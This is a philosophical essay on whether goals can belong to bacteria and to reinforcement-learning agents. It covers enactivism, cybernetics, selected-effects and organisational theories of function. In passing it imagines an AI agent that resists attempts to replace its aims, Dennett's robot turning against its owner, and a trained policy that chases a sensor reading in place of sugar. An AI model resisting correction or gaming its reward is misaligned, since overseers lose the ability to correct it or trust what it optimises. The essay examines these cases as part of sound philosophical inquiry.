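In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Nathaniel Barrett doubts that enactivists are entitled to claim both that dying is bad for a bacterium and that living is good for it. Some norms only rule things out. A speed limit of 70 forbids driving at 80, but it doesn't make 60 any better than 40.

Barrett argues that enactive norms, as most precisely defined, all work like a speed limit. A state is bad for a system if it takes the system outside the range in which it can survive, and all states inside the range are equally good. Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch intended this in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the book that founded enactivism. They rejected the idea that evolution fits each organism to an optimum, and held that an organism need only stay within the limits of what works.

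Barandiaran and Egbert's norms apply only to a cell that will die unless its food supply increases. A cell that already has enough neither breaks a norm by staying where it is nor follows one by swimming towards more sugar. Yet well-fed bacteria also swim up sugar gradients, which is the standard example of bacterial purpose. Barrett thinks nothing that happens inside the safe range even counts as behaviour on Di Paolo's definition.

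Weber and Varela inferred from an organism's precariousness that it affirms its own existence, but Barrett questions this inference. Something can resist falling apart without valuing its continued existence. A soap bubble, for example, returns to a sphere after a draught deforms it, but we don't infer that it prefers to be round. Barrett also doubts that norms of avoidance could account for creativity or enjoyment. But he thinks enactivists can't simply add positive norms, because these seem to conflict with their principle that a system's norms come from its own self-maintenance.

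Enactivists can answer by appealing to adaptivity. In *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), Evan Thompson uses it to explain why more sucrose is better than less. He also adopts the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that each organism has conditions in which it functions best, as well as limits beyond which it can't survive. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he describes the basic norm as a system's continued existence and "flourishing".

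Adaptivity adds degrees of better and worse, but they measure only how near a cell is to dying, so they can't distinguish a flourishing cell from one that is merely safe. That distinction needs another basis, which Thompson's definitions don't provide. Barrett reads Di Paolo's adaptivity in much the same way. He says that the system only ever aims to restore itself, and that any improvement in the restored version is luck.

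Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher suggested another solution, which Barrett thinks enriches the theory considerably. They proposed that one organism can contain several self-maintaining identities, each with its own norms, and that a habit might be one of them. A woman who plays the violin every day keeps up both her skill and her wish to play, which lead her to play again. On this view, a month without practice would be bad for her playing even though it wouldn't threaten her life.

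The proposal accounts for norms that have little to do with staying alive, but it also seems to weaken the case that whatever a system depends on is good for it. Smoking maintains itself as violin practice does, since each cigarette sustains the craving that leads to the next. The habit depends on cigarettes, but that doesn't make them good for the smoker. A defender could say that they are good for the habit, but then "good for" only means "helps to continue", and it matters little that some things are good for a bacterium in that sense.

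Barrett's objection still leaves the bacterium with one possible purpose, because avoiding something is a goal. Sugar would matter only as a means of not dying. The objection is stronger against the idea that all purposes come from self-maintenance, since composing a song or learning the names of the stars doesn't look like a way of not dying.

### Reading our own lives into bacteria

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, doubt that the organisation of a living thing gives it any aims, even negative ones. They side with Maturana, who saw no need for purposes in the theory of autopoiesis. On his view, natural things simply happen as they happen. A living thing determines its own reactions, but so does a washing machine, because pressing its button only triggers what its structure allows. Varela at first agreed with Maturana that value exists only for an observer, but abandoned that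 position in his paper with Weber.

Enactivists and Maturana agree that a bacterium is organised as a loop, in which what it senses depends on how it swims and how it swims depends on what it senses. Villalobos and Ward compare this loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no start or direction. An observer can describe the bacterium as sensing sugar and then swimming towards it, or as swimming and so changing what it senses. Nothing in the loop makes one description more correct. Villalobos and Ward suggest that people see the bacterium as directed at its surroundings because they observe it from within those surroundings.

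Enactivists also point out that a bacterium responds only to certain features of its environment, such as sucrose. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame depends on oxygen but not argon, and that the water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. Nobody credits the flame or the water with a purpose. If neither self-maintenance nor selective response is enough for purpose, enactivists have to explain why the two together would be.

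The comparison with a circle is a good reply to deriving purpose from the loop between sensing and moving. It is less effective against the loop by which a cell produces itself, because that loop can run down, and the difference between continuing and running down doesn't depend on where in the loop an observer starts. A flame can also run down, so something else has to distinguish the cell from the flame. The obvious candidate is adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward mention but set aside. An adaptive, self-producing cell regulates itself by a limit that its own self-production sets, which neither adaptivity nor self-production would achieve alone. This is most of the explanation that Villalobos and Ward ask for, but it doesn't explain why crossing the limit would be bad for the cell and not merely the end of it.

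In a second article, *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016), Villalobos and Ward argue that contemporary enactivism depends on Jonas's inference from human experience to the experience of all organisms. They say that Jonas understood his project rested on an anthropomorphic assumption, and that this assumption conflicts with a basic rule of science against unexplained purposes in nature. Enactivists must therefore either give up the inference or find a conception of science that allows it.

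The article drew several replies. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* objects that Varela's enactivism does try to give a rigorous scientific justification for its claims about purpose. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous, and that the charge also threatens the alternative that Villalobos and Ward build on Maturana's work. If that is right, both theories have the same fault, which gives no support to either.

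Thompson had already taken a bolder position, adopting Jonas's principle that "life can be known only by life". He argues that we can see something as a living being only by drawing on our own experience of being one, and that not even God could recognise an organism from the laws of physics and chemistry alone. Thompson concedes that this argument goes beyond scientific naturalism and doesn't answer ordinary scientific questions, such as whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement.

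Even if Thompson is right about recognition, it doesn't follow that bacteria have purposes. Only someone who can read will recognize a sentence on a wall, but the sentence is there because somebody wrote it. A reader can also find words in random scratches, and her ability to read doesn't tell her which case she is in. Similarly, our experience of striving may let us notice purposes in bacteria, or it may lead us to imagine them. To find out which, an enactivist needs evidence about the bacterium, and the available evidence is again closure, precariousness and adaptivity.

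Enactivists therefore face a trade-off. If they rely on Jonas, "good for the bacterium" means something close to what it means for us, but the claim is weakly supported. Organisation alone supports the claim much better, but the phrase may then mean little more than "helps the bacterium to go on existing".

### Spiders, corals and offspring

Reproduction is a problem even for the modest claim that whatever helps a system to go on existing is better for it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, describes the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all his life in a den, ambushing prey. To mate, he has to leave the den and face the uncertainties outside, because no female will come to him. Godfrey-Smith uses the example against a different theory, on which organisms act so as to make what they sense less surprising, but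 it is just as much a problem for the life-based criterion. By that criterion, the spider does worse by going out to mate than by staying in his den until he dies.

Godfrey-Smith's other example is the coral. Many corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to cues from the environment. If a coral releases at the same time as others of its species, its eggs and sperm can combine with theirs. The coral can time this well or badly, but it never detects the result. Adaptivity can't account for the difference, since a coral that releases at the wrong time gets no closer to death and has nothing to detect or correct. Mating and spawning seem as purposive as anything else that spiders and corals do, so it would be odd for a theory of biological purpose to leave them out.

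Theorists of closure had already met a version of this problem with sperm. They explain what a heart is for by saying that it helps maintain the body that maintains it, but sperm do not help maintain the body that makes them. Cristian Saborido, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno replied in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011) that an organisation can outlast any individual that has it, and that parent and offspring belong to one self-maintaining organisation, which sperm help maintain. On this view, the spider's outing is self-maintenance over a longer period.

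The reply works best for bacteria. When *E. coli* divides, its two daughters share its membrane, enzymes and ribosomes and go on making more of them without interruption. It is natural to treat the mother and daughters as stages of one process, like a spore and the cell that grows from it. The reply is harder to apply to the spider, because a spiderling has two parents, so the wider organisation branches and merges through a whole population. Under Montévil and Mossio's rule against splitting, a father and his young are also not one system, just as the cat and her kitten were not.

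The reply also changes who benefits. Going out could be good for an organisation that spans generations without being good for the spider. The purpose would then belong first to the line of spiders, and the individual would serve it much as a worker bee serves the colony. That would be a strange conclusion for defenders of the criterion, who set out to explain how a single bacterium could have a purpose of its own. Godfrey-Smith considers a similar reply his opponents might make, that the population registers the results of spawning even though the coral doesn't. Following Paul Griffiths, he objects that this leaves the behaviour of individuals entirely unconstrained.

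A defender might argue instead that survival comes first, because only a living spider can mate. Thompson makes the general point that reproduction presupposes an individual that produces itself. But a precondition of a goal needn't be the goal. A mountaineer has to eat to reach the summit, yet she doesn't climb in order to eat. The spider may equally be staying alive in order to mate. Thompson does allow that reproduction is part of the organisation of any self-producing system that reproduces. If so, reproduction can be among the system's purposes, but precariousness doesn't explain why, since a spider that never mates decays no faster.

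### Responding to value and feeling it

Some people will think that nothing can be good for a thing that feels nothing. Enactivists could satisfy them by showing that every organism feels, and Thompson asks whether they can. He uses "feeling" to mean having pleasant, unpleasant, or perhaps neutral states. He constructs an argument on the enactivists' behalf, in which an adaptive, self-producing system responds to some conditions as better and to others as worse. According to this argument, a system must feel attracted and repelled to respond in this way, so every organism has feelings.

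Thompson finds the step to feeling unsupported. A bacterium might respond to sugar in all the ways that biologists observe without finding it pleasant. That supposition isn't contradictory, and as long as researchers can explain the behaviour without feeling, they have no reason to infer feeling from it. Jonas had linked value to feeling, and Weber and Varela wrote of a "subjective dimension" in the simplest organisms, but none of them explained how one leads to the other. Thompson also notes that immune systems and insect colonies seem to be autonomous in the enactive sense, although people don't usually think of them as feeling individuals. He finds the case for limiting feeling to animals inconclusive too, so he doesn't conclude that bacteria feel nothing.

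This admission doesn't refute the life-based criterion, which concerns purpose and not feeling. But Thompson's reasoning also applies to an earlier step, where he doesn't use it. He treats it as a founding principle of enactivism that an adaptive, precarious and closed system responds to value. A sceptic can ask why a system couldn't regulate itself exactly as a bacterium does without anything being good or bad for it. That seems to involve no contradiction either. Biologists can also explain what the bacterium does without mentioning value, as Barandiaran and Egbert accept when they say that norms have no causal effect.

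Thompson thinks scientists may legitimately assume that all organisms feel, and then see whether the assumption leads to better models and experiments. An enactivist could defend the assumption that self-maintenance creates value in the same way, and that assumption has already led to some good work, including Barandiaran and Egbert's model. But the work may have succeeded because the assumption led researchers to study the conditions under which cells survive, which are worth studying whether or not survival is good for the cell.

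### A robot that nothing can harm

Even if self-maintenance is enough to give a system a purpose, the trained agent could have purposes from another source, unless self-maintenance is also necessary. In her essay "The Objectivist Ethics", the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand gave a well-known argument that only living things can have goals. She asked readers to imagine an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect in any way. She argued that the robot would have nothing to gain or lose, so it could have no values or goals. Only a living thing constantly faces the alternative of life or death, and on her view this alternative makes values possible.

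The philosopher Robert Nozick criticised Ayn Rand's argument in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand*, as quoted on the blog Check Your Premises, the objection is that Rand assumes what she has to prove, that a non-living thing can't be harmed. Robots can damage or destroy themselves by performing badly. A Mars rover that miscalculates a slope may roll over and never move again, so by Rand's reasoning it has something to lose and can have values.

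Defenders of the life-based criterion have a better answer to this than Rand has. They can say that the rover is vulnerable but not precarious, because it would remain intact for years if it did nothing, whereas a bacterium that did nothing would fall apart. But they must then give up the idea that having something to lose is enough for having goals, and explain why being destroyed by inactivity counts while being destroyed by rolling down a slope does not.

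Nozick also asked why the robot couldn't read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and act on the values it recommends. Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand, replied in a 1977 letter that Check Your Premises later published. The robot's movements might change, he wrote, but their outcome would make no difference to it, so they would have effects but no goal. Binswanger imagined an indestructible robot that gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it walks. Apart from what its designer wanted, he saw no basis for calling the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect. He thought we can draw this distinction for a heart partly because pumping blood benefits the organism and the sound of the heartbeat doesn't.

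There is a basis, though, and we can check it by knocking over the piles and rubbing out the footprints. If the robot rebuilds the piles, finds a way around obstacles to reach more stones, and ignores the footprints, its activity is directed at the piles. A thermostat can pass a similar test, so this doesn't show that the goal is the robot's own. It does show that we can tell a goal from a side effect without considering whether anything lives or dies.

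Binswanger's claim that the outcome "makes no difference to it" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the outcome doesn't affect whether the robot goes on existing, which is true by stipulation, or that the outcome doesn't matter to the robot. He needs the second reading, which follows from the first only if nothing can matter to a thing except what bears on its survival. He does hold something like this view, since he says that there is no "spare time" in regard to life and that whatever a person does either supports her life or works against it. By his standard, a male spider that leaves its den to mate has no goal in doing so.

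Rand's example of an indestructible robot removes more than the possibility of dying. If nothing can change the robot in any respect, it can't see a stone, remember where it put one or notice that a pile has collapsed, so it couldn't pursue a goal even if it could be destroyed. A fairer test would remove only the danger and leave perception, memory and learning intact.

Suppose a composer who has worked on an opera for ten years becomes invulnerable overnight. Her body no longer decays or needs food, and nothing can injure her, but she thinks and hears as she did before. The next morning she decides that the ending of the third act doesn't work and tries another. She can still fail, since she may never get the opera right. She would lose the purposes that served her survival, such as eating lunch and looking before crossing the road. But finishing the opera never served her survival, and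 it is hard to believe that it stopped being her own purpose.

Enactivists may reply that the composer is no longer alive. Thompson quotes Di Paolo's remark that life without precariousness wouldn't be a better life, because "it simply would not be life at all". That may be true, but whether only living things have purposes is the question at issue. A more promising reply is that her aims are still hers because she formed them while she was precarious. This would make the criterion depend on a system's past. Defenders who say a dormant spore meets the criterion already partly accept this, but the spore can resume its self-production and the composer never will. If a system's past alone is enough, its current self-maintenance no longer matters.

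A purer test would be an agent that has never been precarious, has stable aims, changes its plans when they fail, and resists attempts to replace its aims. Functionalists will probably say that it has purposes of its own, and followers of Jonas will see only a sophisticated machine, so imagining the case won't persuade either side. The composer is better evidence because almost everyone agrees that she had purposes to begin with, and becoming invulnerable doesn't seem to take them away. Her case shows that a system needn't be precarious now to have purposes of its own, but it doesn't show that a trained agent has any.

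The numbered argument for the life-based criterion treats a bacterium's continued existence as a goal of its activity, and that step is still open to dispute. But a reader can accept it, along with the norm that comes with it, and still think that some AI agents have purposes of their own. The argument's conclusion against them depends on the seventh step, the premise that nothing has intrinsic purposes in any other way. The composer counts against that premise. To defend it, proponents would have to show that every other way a goal might come to belong to a system fails.

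## Other accounts of what makes a goal a system's own

Several accounts of goals contradict the premise that a system can get purposes of its own only by maintaining itself. Some base a system's goals on how it directs its behavior, and others on how it came to direct its behavior that way. These accounts are easier to compare when applied to two systems that behave alike.

The two cases are *E. coli* in a sugar gradient and a computer program that has learned to climb the same gradient. Physicists have built programs much like this one. *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a learning agent, modelled on *E. coli*, that runs and tumbles through an uneven field of attractant. In *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning*, Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that also secretes the attractant it follows. With learning,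 it reached the area around the peak sooner than with ordinary chemotaxis and was more likely to be there in the long run.

Engineers call the rule such an agent uses to choose its actions a policy. Suppose a policy takes two numbers, the sugar level now and the level a moment ago, and chooses whether the agent runs or tumbles. At each step of training, the agent receives a reward equal to the sugar level at its location. Once it reliably moves toward more sugar, the engineers stop the training and freeze the policy's parameters. The agent then behaves much as the bacterium does, running for longer while the sugar level is rising. But it doesn't use sugar for anything, and it would stay exactly as it is if it never found any.

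### Goals as steering

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified a thing's behaviour by what goes into it and what comes out, without considering what it is made of. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for it, and active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as reaching another object. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

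Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that only some machines behave purposefully. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands are not heading for any final position. People aim guns at targets, but a gun works the same way when someone fires it at random. They called a torpedo that homes in on its target "intrinsically purposeful", because seeking a target is part of how it works. They didn't mean that the torpedo has any purpose apart from the navy's, so they used "intrinsic" in a weaker sense than the one at issue in the debate about life.

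On their account, the torpedo's behaviour is purposeful because it is guided by negative feedback, which means that the remaining gap between the torpedo and its goal controls what it does next. A machine that steers by feedback towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing back further each time, until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. The approach appealed to scientists because one explanation covered both a machine and a person.

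Both gradient climbers, *E. coli* and the policy, count as purposeful on Rosenblueth and colleagues' account. *E. coli* doesn't measure its distance from the richest spot, but they also counted an amoeba that follows a source without predicting where the source will go. The recent change in sugar level guides both the cell and the policy. Since they classify systems only by behaviour, they must treat two systems that behave alike the same.

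Ashby gave a similar answer in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where a goal is a state in which a system is stable. In the 1940s he had built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system could find such a state for itself. Its four connected units each had a swinging magnet. Whenever a magnet swung too far, a switch changed that unit's connections and kept changing them until the whole machine became stable. Ashby thought animals adapt in much the same way when something vital, such as body temperature, leaves its safe range. By this standard the area around the sugar peak is a goal for both climbers, because each tends to return there.

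The biologist Daniel McShea, in *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), describes goal-directed behaviour by two marks. Persistence is a tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is a tendency to find that path from different starting points. *E. coli* shows persistence when it resumes climbing a sugar gradient after a current sweeps it off course, and plasticity when it starts the climb from any side of the sugar. McShea explains both marks by something larger that surrounds the system and guides it wherever it is, in this case the gradient. The same gradient guides the policy, so he has no reason to treat the bacterium and the policy differently.

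One objection to control accounts is that they also give goals to pendulums and thermostats. A pendulum returns to rest after a push from either side. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude it because the energy of its swing comes from the push, but they can't exclude a thermostat-controlled boiler, which burns its own fuel and corrects its own error. McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so he can say that a thermostat has very little of it, since it responds to one quantity in one way. That is a reasonable answer to whether a thermostat is goal-directed at all. But the householder sets the temperature, and control accounts don't distinguish a goal that someone sets for a system from one that is the system's own.

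Control accounts explain why it is useful to talk about goals. In August 2026, METR's investigators explained some AI agents' behavior by citing the agents' aims, and a proponent of control accounts can accept such explanations without asking whether the agents are alive.

Errors are a harder problem for control accounts than thermostats are. Suppose a mutation reverses the link between a bacterium's receptors and its motors, so that it swims away from sugar and starves. The bacterium shows persistence and plasticity, and it ends up in the same sort of place wherever it starts. Judged by its behaviour alone, it has the goal of avoiding sugar and achieves it very well. The natural description is that something has gone wrong with it, but that description requires a standard that the cell's present behaviour doesn't supply.

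### Goals from a history of selection

Ruth Millikan based such a standard on a trait's history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she held that a trait's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why traits of its kind survived and multiplied. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. This selected-effects account is now a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. On this account, a trait can have a function it hardly ever performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but sperm exist because some of their predecessors did.

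On this account, the reversed bacterium has its receptors and motors because they took its ancestors towards food, and in this cell they fail to do so. The account also explains two cases that are difficult for the life-based criterion, the spider that leaves his den to mate and the coral that spawns at the wrong time. Both animals inherited their dispositions because these led to offspring, so the standard of success is reproduction rather than survival.

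The policy has no ancestors, and nothing like natural selection produced it. But training shaped it according to the effects of its actions. Whether this gives it functions depends on how closely training resembles selection.

### The parameter update as selection

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by small steps, which engineers often write as:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and J(θ) is the average total reward the policy earns with them. The gradient ∇J(θ) gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases J fastest, and α sets the size of the step. In practice, the training program estimates the gradient from the scores of many attempts.

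Take a policy with a single parameter, which sets the probability p of running on when the sugar level has risen:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

If running on gives a reward of 1 and tumbling gives 0, the average reward J is p, and its gradient is p(1 − p). If θ starts at 0, the policy runs on half the time. With α = 2, the first update raises θ by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which raises p to 0.62. The next two updates raise p to 0.73 and then 0.80. The policy runs on more often because running on was followed by reward, not because of an instruction to run on.

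Population genetics contains a very similar expression. If a fraction p of a population carries a variant that multiplies faster than the alternative by a small amount s, then p grows at the rate p(1 − p)s. The training step applies p(1 − p) to the parameter θ, while selection applies it to p itself, so the two processes run at different speeds. But both need variation to change anything, because p(1 − p) is zero if every cell already carries the variant or the policy always runs on.

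The resemblance goes beyond this toy case. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande described how selection changes the average value of a trait, z̄:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

W̄ is the population's average fitness, and G measures how much heritable variation there is. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes this equation as "literally gradient ascent", with G in place of α. The paper also reports that other researchers have written an evolutionary algorithm that becomes equivalent, in the limit, to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) claims that a single law covers both learning algorithms and natural selection.

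That law comes from an equation George Price published in 1970, which divides any change in a population's average into parts. *Direct From Darwin* calls the Price equation foundational but tautological. Its generality limits what it can show about functions. When waves carry small pebbles away from a beach, the average size of the remaining pebbles rises. The equation describes this as well as it describes changes in finches' beaks, but no pebble has the function of being large. The shared mathematics makes it reasonable to compare training with selection, but it doesn't settle whether training confers functions.

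### When learning gives a system a goal

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can give a system's features functions, and that one sort of learning also gives the system goals. Training preserves some of a network's weights because of their effects, much as natural selection preserves some traits in a population. In each case, feedback from the environment determines what stays. A feature that persists in this way has the function of producing the effect that preserved it.

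Something can persist because of an effect without that effect being its function. In a well-known example from Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts natural selection and learning from feedback as two processes that confer functions, because both build complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. The gas leak has no history of improvement through either process, though Shea doesn't look for one formula to exclude all such cases.

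Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart can do its job well or badly, but it isn't an agent. To explain what else is needed, Butlin draws on Fred Dretske, who thought that behaviour counts as action only if learning has caused an internal state to control it. In one example, a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because eating them is rewarding, that state comes to cause pecking.

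However, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, passes the same test. Its training linked internal patterns that go with pictures of pandas, for example, to the right label. AlexNet has a function, but few people would say that it pursues anything. Butlin traces the difference to two facts about its training. The training program supplied the correct label for each picture, and AlexNet's answers did not affect which picture came next. AlexNet therefore could not learn to choose an action for the sake of what it would make possible later.

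Reinforcement learning works differently, because an action changes the situation that the learner faces next. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the training program moves this estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is again the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose a gradient climber leaves a small pocket of sugar and crosses a poorer stretch towards a richer one. It had estimated the value of this move at 10. The immediate reward is only 1, but the best action from the new position has an estimated value of 20, and γ is 0.9. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 9, so the estimate for the move goes up because the move brings the richer patch within reach.

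On Butlin's account, a system has a goal if learning of this kind has shaped it to produce some of its outputs because they contribute to success over a whole series of exchanges with its surroundings. The goal belongs to the system rather than to one of its parts, because the whole system goes through the series. He adds that a policy keeps its goals after engineers freeze it, because its training still explains why it acts as it does. The gradient-climbing policy has a goal on this account, since each run changes the sugar level it meets next and its training took account of total reward.

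Natural selection shaped the circuit of *E. coli* over many generations, but a single cell doesn't learn to run when the sugar level is rising. Since Butlin makes learning a condition of agency, the bacterium would seem to have parts with functions but no goals, which is the reverse of the life-based verdict. He leaves biological cases for later work, though he says it would count in his favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. He requires learning because plants and thermostats would otherwise qualify. That worry is sensible, but it suggests that he and those who say the bacterium has goals are using "goal" for different things.

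His account has an odd result for copies. Suppose engineers record what the trained policy does in every situation and train a second network to imitate it, correcting each answer separately. The two then behave identically, but on his view only the original acts for a goal, because the copy's training never depended on the consequences of its actions. Developers often train one language model to imitate another, so this could plausibly happen. His account would make it impossible to tell whether a goal is a system's own from anything the system now does or contains.

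In 2022 Butlin also argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs. Today's AI agents are trained further on long tasks, where editing a file changes what the agent reads next and the score may come only at the end. By his test, this training can give them goals. The goal need not be whatever a user asks for, since training preserves behaviour that scored well.

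### The reward belongs to the designer

A defender of the life-based criterion will object that someone chose the reward. The engineers wanted a program that climbs towards sugar, so they made sugar the reward. The standard that the policy meets or misses is therefore the engineers', just as the temperature set on a thermostat is the householder's.

Daniel Dennett answered a closely related objection by claiming that our own purposes are derived too. The objection concerned intentionality, the capacity of thoughts and words to be about something. Some philosophers held that people have it in their own right, while machines only get it from their makers. As Nanay (2006) points out, Dennett did not deny that the intentionality of computers is derived, but argued that human intentionality is derived "in just the same way".

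Dennett argued mainly through a story about a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and decides to hibernate until 2401. She builds a robot to carry her capsule and keep it safe and supplied with energy. Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that she can't foresee. It may have to compete or ally with other robots. It may even take up projects that work against her, perhaps because another robot has persuaded it to.

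Dennett thought that anyone who insists the robot's aims are only its owner's must also say that our aims are only those of our genes. He took from Richard Dawkins the idea that natural selection built human beings as vehicles for their genes, and people also take up projects that do their genes no good. If being designed for something else's benefit means that a system's aims are not its own, then no person has aims of their own.

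The weak point of this argument is that genes want nothing and natural selection has no plans, so neither can give us its purposes as an engineer gives hers to a machine. Dennett saw this difficulty and asked how literal purposes could depend on metaphorical ones. He answered that selection can favour a design for a reason without anyone representing that reason. Hearts, for example, survived because they pump. This is a good account of where functions come from, but it means that our purposes are derived only in the sense of having a source, and not in the sense that they are someone else's, as a coffee machine's are.

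Even so, Dennett's story undermines the objection about reward, which assumes that a goal can't belong to a system if somebody else intended the system to have it. A couple may decide before their daughter is born that she will love music, and then fill the house with it and praise her whenever she sings. If they succeed, the love of music is hers, although they planned it and supplied the rewards. The comparison shows that a designer's intention isn't enough to deny a system goals of its own. It doesn't show that the policy has such goals, because the girl was already a creature with wants and the policy was not.

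Training can also reward behaviour that the designer didn't want. Suppose that the policy's sugar sensor also responds to warmth, and the training program calculates the reward from the sensor's reading. If there was a heater in the training environment, the policy may have learned to climb towards it. The engineers didn't want that, but the selected-effects account implies that the policy's disposition is for raising the reading, since that effect preserved it. *E. coli* makes a comparable mistake when it swims towards fucose, but the account implies that its disposition is for reaching nourishing sugars, because only those helped the cell's ancestors to multiply.

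If sugar and a high reading always went together in training, nothing in the policy's history determines whether its purpose is to get sugar or to get a high reading. Dennett thought that in such cases there is no further fact to find, for machines or for organisms. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, and one can say either that its eye misidentified the pellet as a fly or that it correctly detected a small dark moving thing. Defenders of the life-based criterion may think their account handles such cases better, because only the fly can feed the frog.

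In a paper about whether AI could be conscious, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026, *Position*) make a more basic objection. They reject the suggestion that reinforcement learning "grows" an AI system much as an embryo grows, because training only modifies the weights on a static substrate to minimise a loss that comes from outside, whereas an embryo builds itself, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. They conclude that an organism's drive is inherent, while an AI system's goal is imposed. Their paper relies elsewhere on the view that experience is the fundamental reality, but this argument doesn't need it.

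It is true that training changes a model's parameters without producing any part of the chips that store them. But a selected-effects theorist compares training with evolution, not with the growth of an embryo, and natural selection doesn't build anything either. It changes how common certain genes are, and the building happens afterwards in each organism. The loss comes from outside the model, but selection also depends on something outside the organism, since the environment determines which traits survive.

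The remaining objection is that training, unlike evolution, adjusts things that don't build themselves. When a dog learns to fetch a newspaper, feedback also adjusts connections in its brain, and the dog ends up with a new aim. Bekkers and Ciaunica can reply that learning only redirected purposes the dog's body had already given it. That is plausible for a dog that works for biscuits. But to extend the reply to all learning, they must assume that feedback can only redirect purposes, not create them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

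### Functions from present organisation

Suppose that a chemist assembles a cell that matches *E. coli* atom for atom. The new cell swims towards sugar, feeds and divides, but on the selected-effects account none of its parts has a function yet, because it has no ancestors. Defenders of the account accept this counterintuitive result. Philosophers usually discuss the human version, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact replica of an adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin thinks Swampman would not be an agent straight away.

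Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno avoid this cost in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), which bases functions on closure, the mutual dependence among the parts of a self-maintaining system. On their account, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

- It contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
- The organisation, in turn, produces and maintains the trait.
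- The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces several distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

The last condition excludes the candle flame, which maintains itself but has no distinct parts that do different jobs. The chemist's cell meets all three conditions as soon as it starts working, since its receptors guide it to food and the food helps it make receptors. The policy meets none of the conditions. Its parameters steer a simulated cell well, but the steering does nothing to maintain the parameters.

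Justin Garson argued in *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) that accounts of this kind are too liberal, because they give a function to anything that helps maintain a system that in turn maintains it. He found three attempts to restrict them unsatisfactory. For example, a man's damaged knee might keep him out of an army that is about to lose most of its soldiers. His body maintains the knee, and the knee has helped to maintain his body, so these accounts would imply that the knee has the function of keeping him out of the army, which it doesn't.

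An organisational theorist can answer that a knee's function depends on what knees generally contribute, which is walking. But then she has to say which other knees count, and the natural answer is those that share an ancestry with this one. The same need arises with the reversed bacterium. Its circuit doesn't help to maintain it now, so on a strict reading the circuit has no function and can't malfunction.

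In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* (2016), Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez drew a stronger conclusion from traits that benefit only the next generation. Organisational theorists had explained the function of sperm by treating parents and offspring as one self-maintaining organisation. Artiga and Martínez argued that any plausible solution of this sort turns the organisational account into a version of the etiological account, which explains functions by causal history, and leaves it with no real advantage over that account.

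If Artiga and Martínez are right, defenders of the life-based criterion can't say that the bacterium's functions come from its present activity and the policy's only from its past, because both would come from a history in which effects preserved their causes. The histories still differ, because one consists of organisms that maintained themselves and the other of updates to a file, but a defender has to explain why only the first kind confers purposes. She can narrow the objection by separating the function of a part from the goal of the whole. Their argument concerns what sperm are for, and a bacterium could have survival as its goal even if the functions of its parts depend on ancestry.

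### Agents without cognition

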